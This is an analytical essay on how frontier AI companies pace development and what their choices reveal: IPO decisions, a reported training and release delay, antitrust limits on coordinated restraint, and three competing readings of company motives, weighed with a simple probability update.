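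Financial choices are easier to see. OpenAI promised to delay its stock market listing, while Anthropic went ahead with its own in November. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. But a listing raises money that a company could spend on safety, so the choice to list or delay is weak evidence of how worried a company is.

The Straits Times reported that by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei announced the delay in pre-training on 30 November, so by early December rivals had had less than a week to respond, and it was too soon to say whether any would match it.

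Even companies that want to match each other's restraint face a legal obstacle, probably antitrust law. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

American antitrust law generally lets companies respond to each other's moves independently but forbids them to agree to restrict output. In principle, the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model could be legal, since each firm slows down because it expects the other to do the same. But to make such restraint reliable, firms must state their conditions, reveal their progress and threaten to speed up again, and cartels do much the same to keep prices high. The legal risk therefore falls on companies that cooperate, even though a commitment needs a penalty for those that don't.

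A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with one another. The speed limit among Amodei's five principles would be such a law.

### Three readings of the same conduct

On the most favourable reading, these companies are conditional cooperators. They would slow down if others did, and they are taking small steps alone while asking for rules that would cover everyone. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that some risks require government action that binds all companies, as Lawfare notes. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a purely self-interested company could also want such rules, so asking for them does not prove goodwill.

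A sceptic could call most of these commitments cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and that the speaker loses nothing by making. The term describes the January statements well and the accord fairly well. It fits a postponed training run or a paused release less well, since both probably cost money. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

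Karpf favours a third reading, that the proposals protect companies already ahead. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it wants the government to require testing and auditing it already does. Some details count against this reading. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably want the opposite. Several bills also exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

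The conduct so far fits all three readings, so it does not show which is correct. Suppose an observer starts by giving each a one-in-three chance. The observer puts the probability that a company would both call for common rules and accept a short delay at 70 per cent if it were a conditional cooperator, 50 per cent if it were only talking, and 60 per cent if it were protecting its position. After seeing the company do both, the observer should revise the chances of the three readings to 39, 28 and 33 per cent. More cases would help only if they were independent, and the six signatures on the accord are closer to one case than six because the president had gathered the companies together. The readings can also overlap, since a company might sincerely want a joint slowdown and also prefer the version that preserves its lead.

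Better evidence would come from cases where the readings predict different behaviour. A conditional cooperator would hold back when a rival visibly slowed down, even if it could use the time to pull ahead. A company protecting its lead would lose interest in limits on development speed once it fell behind. Anthropic's decision in January will show whether the company extends its delay when its own safety work is unfinished, but will reveal little about reciprocity unless a rival has also slowed down by then.
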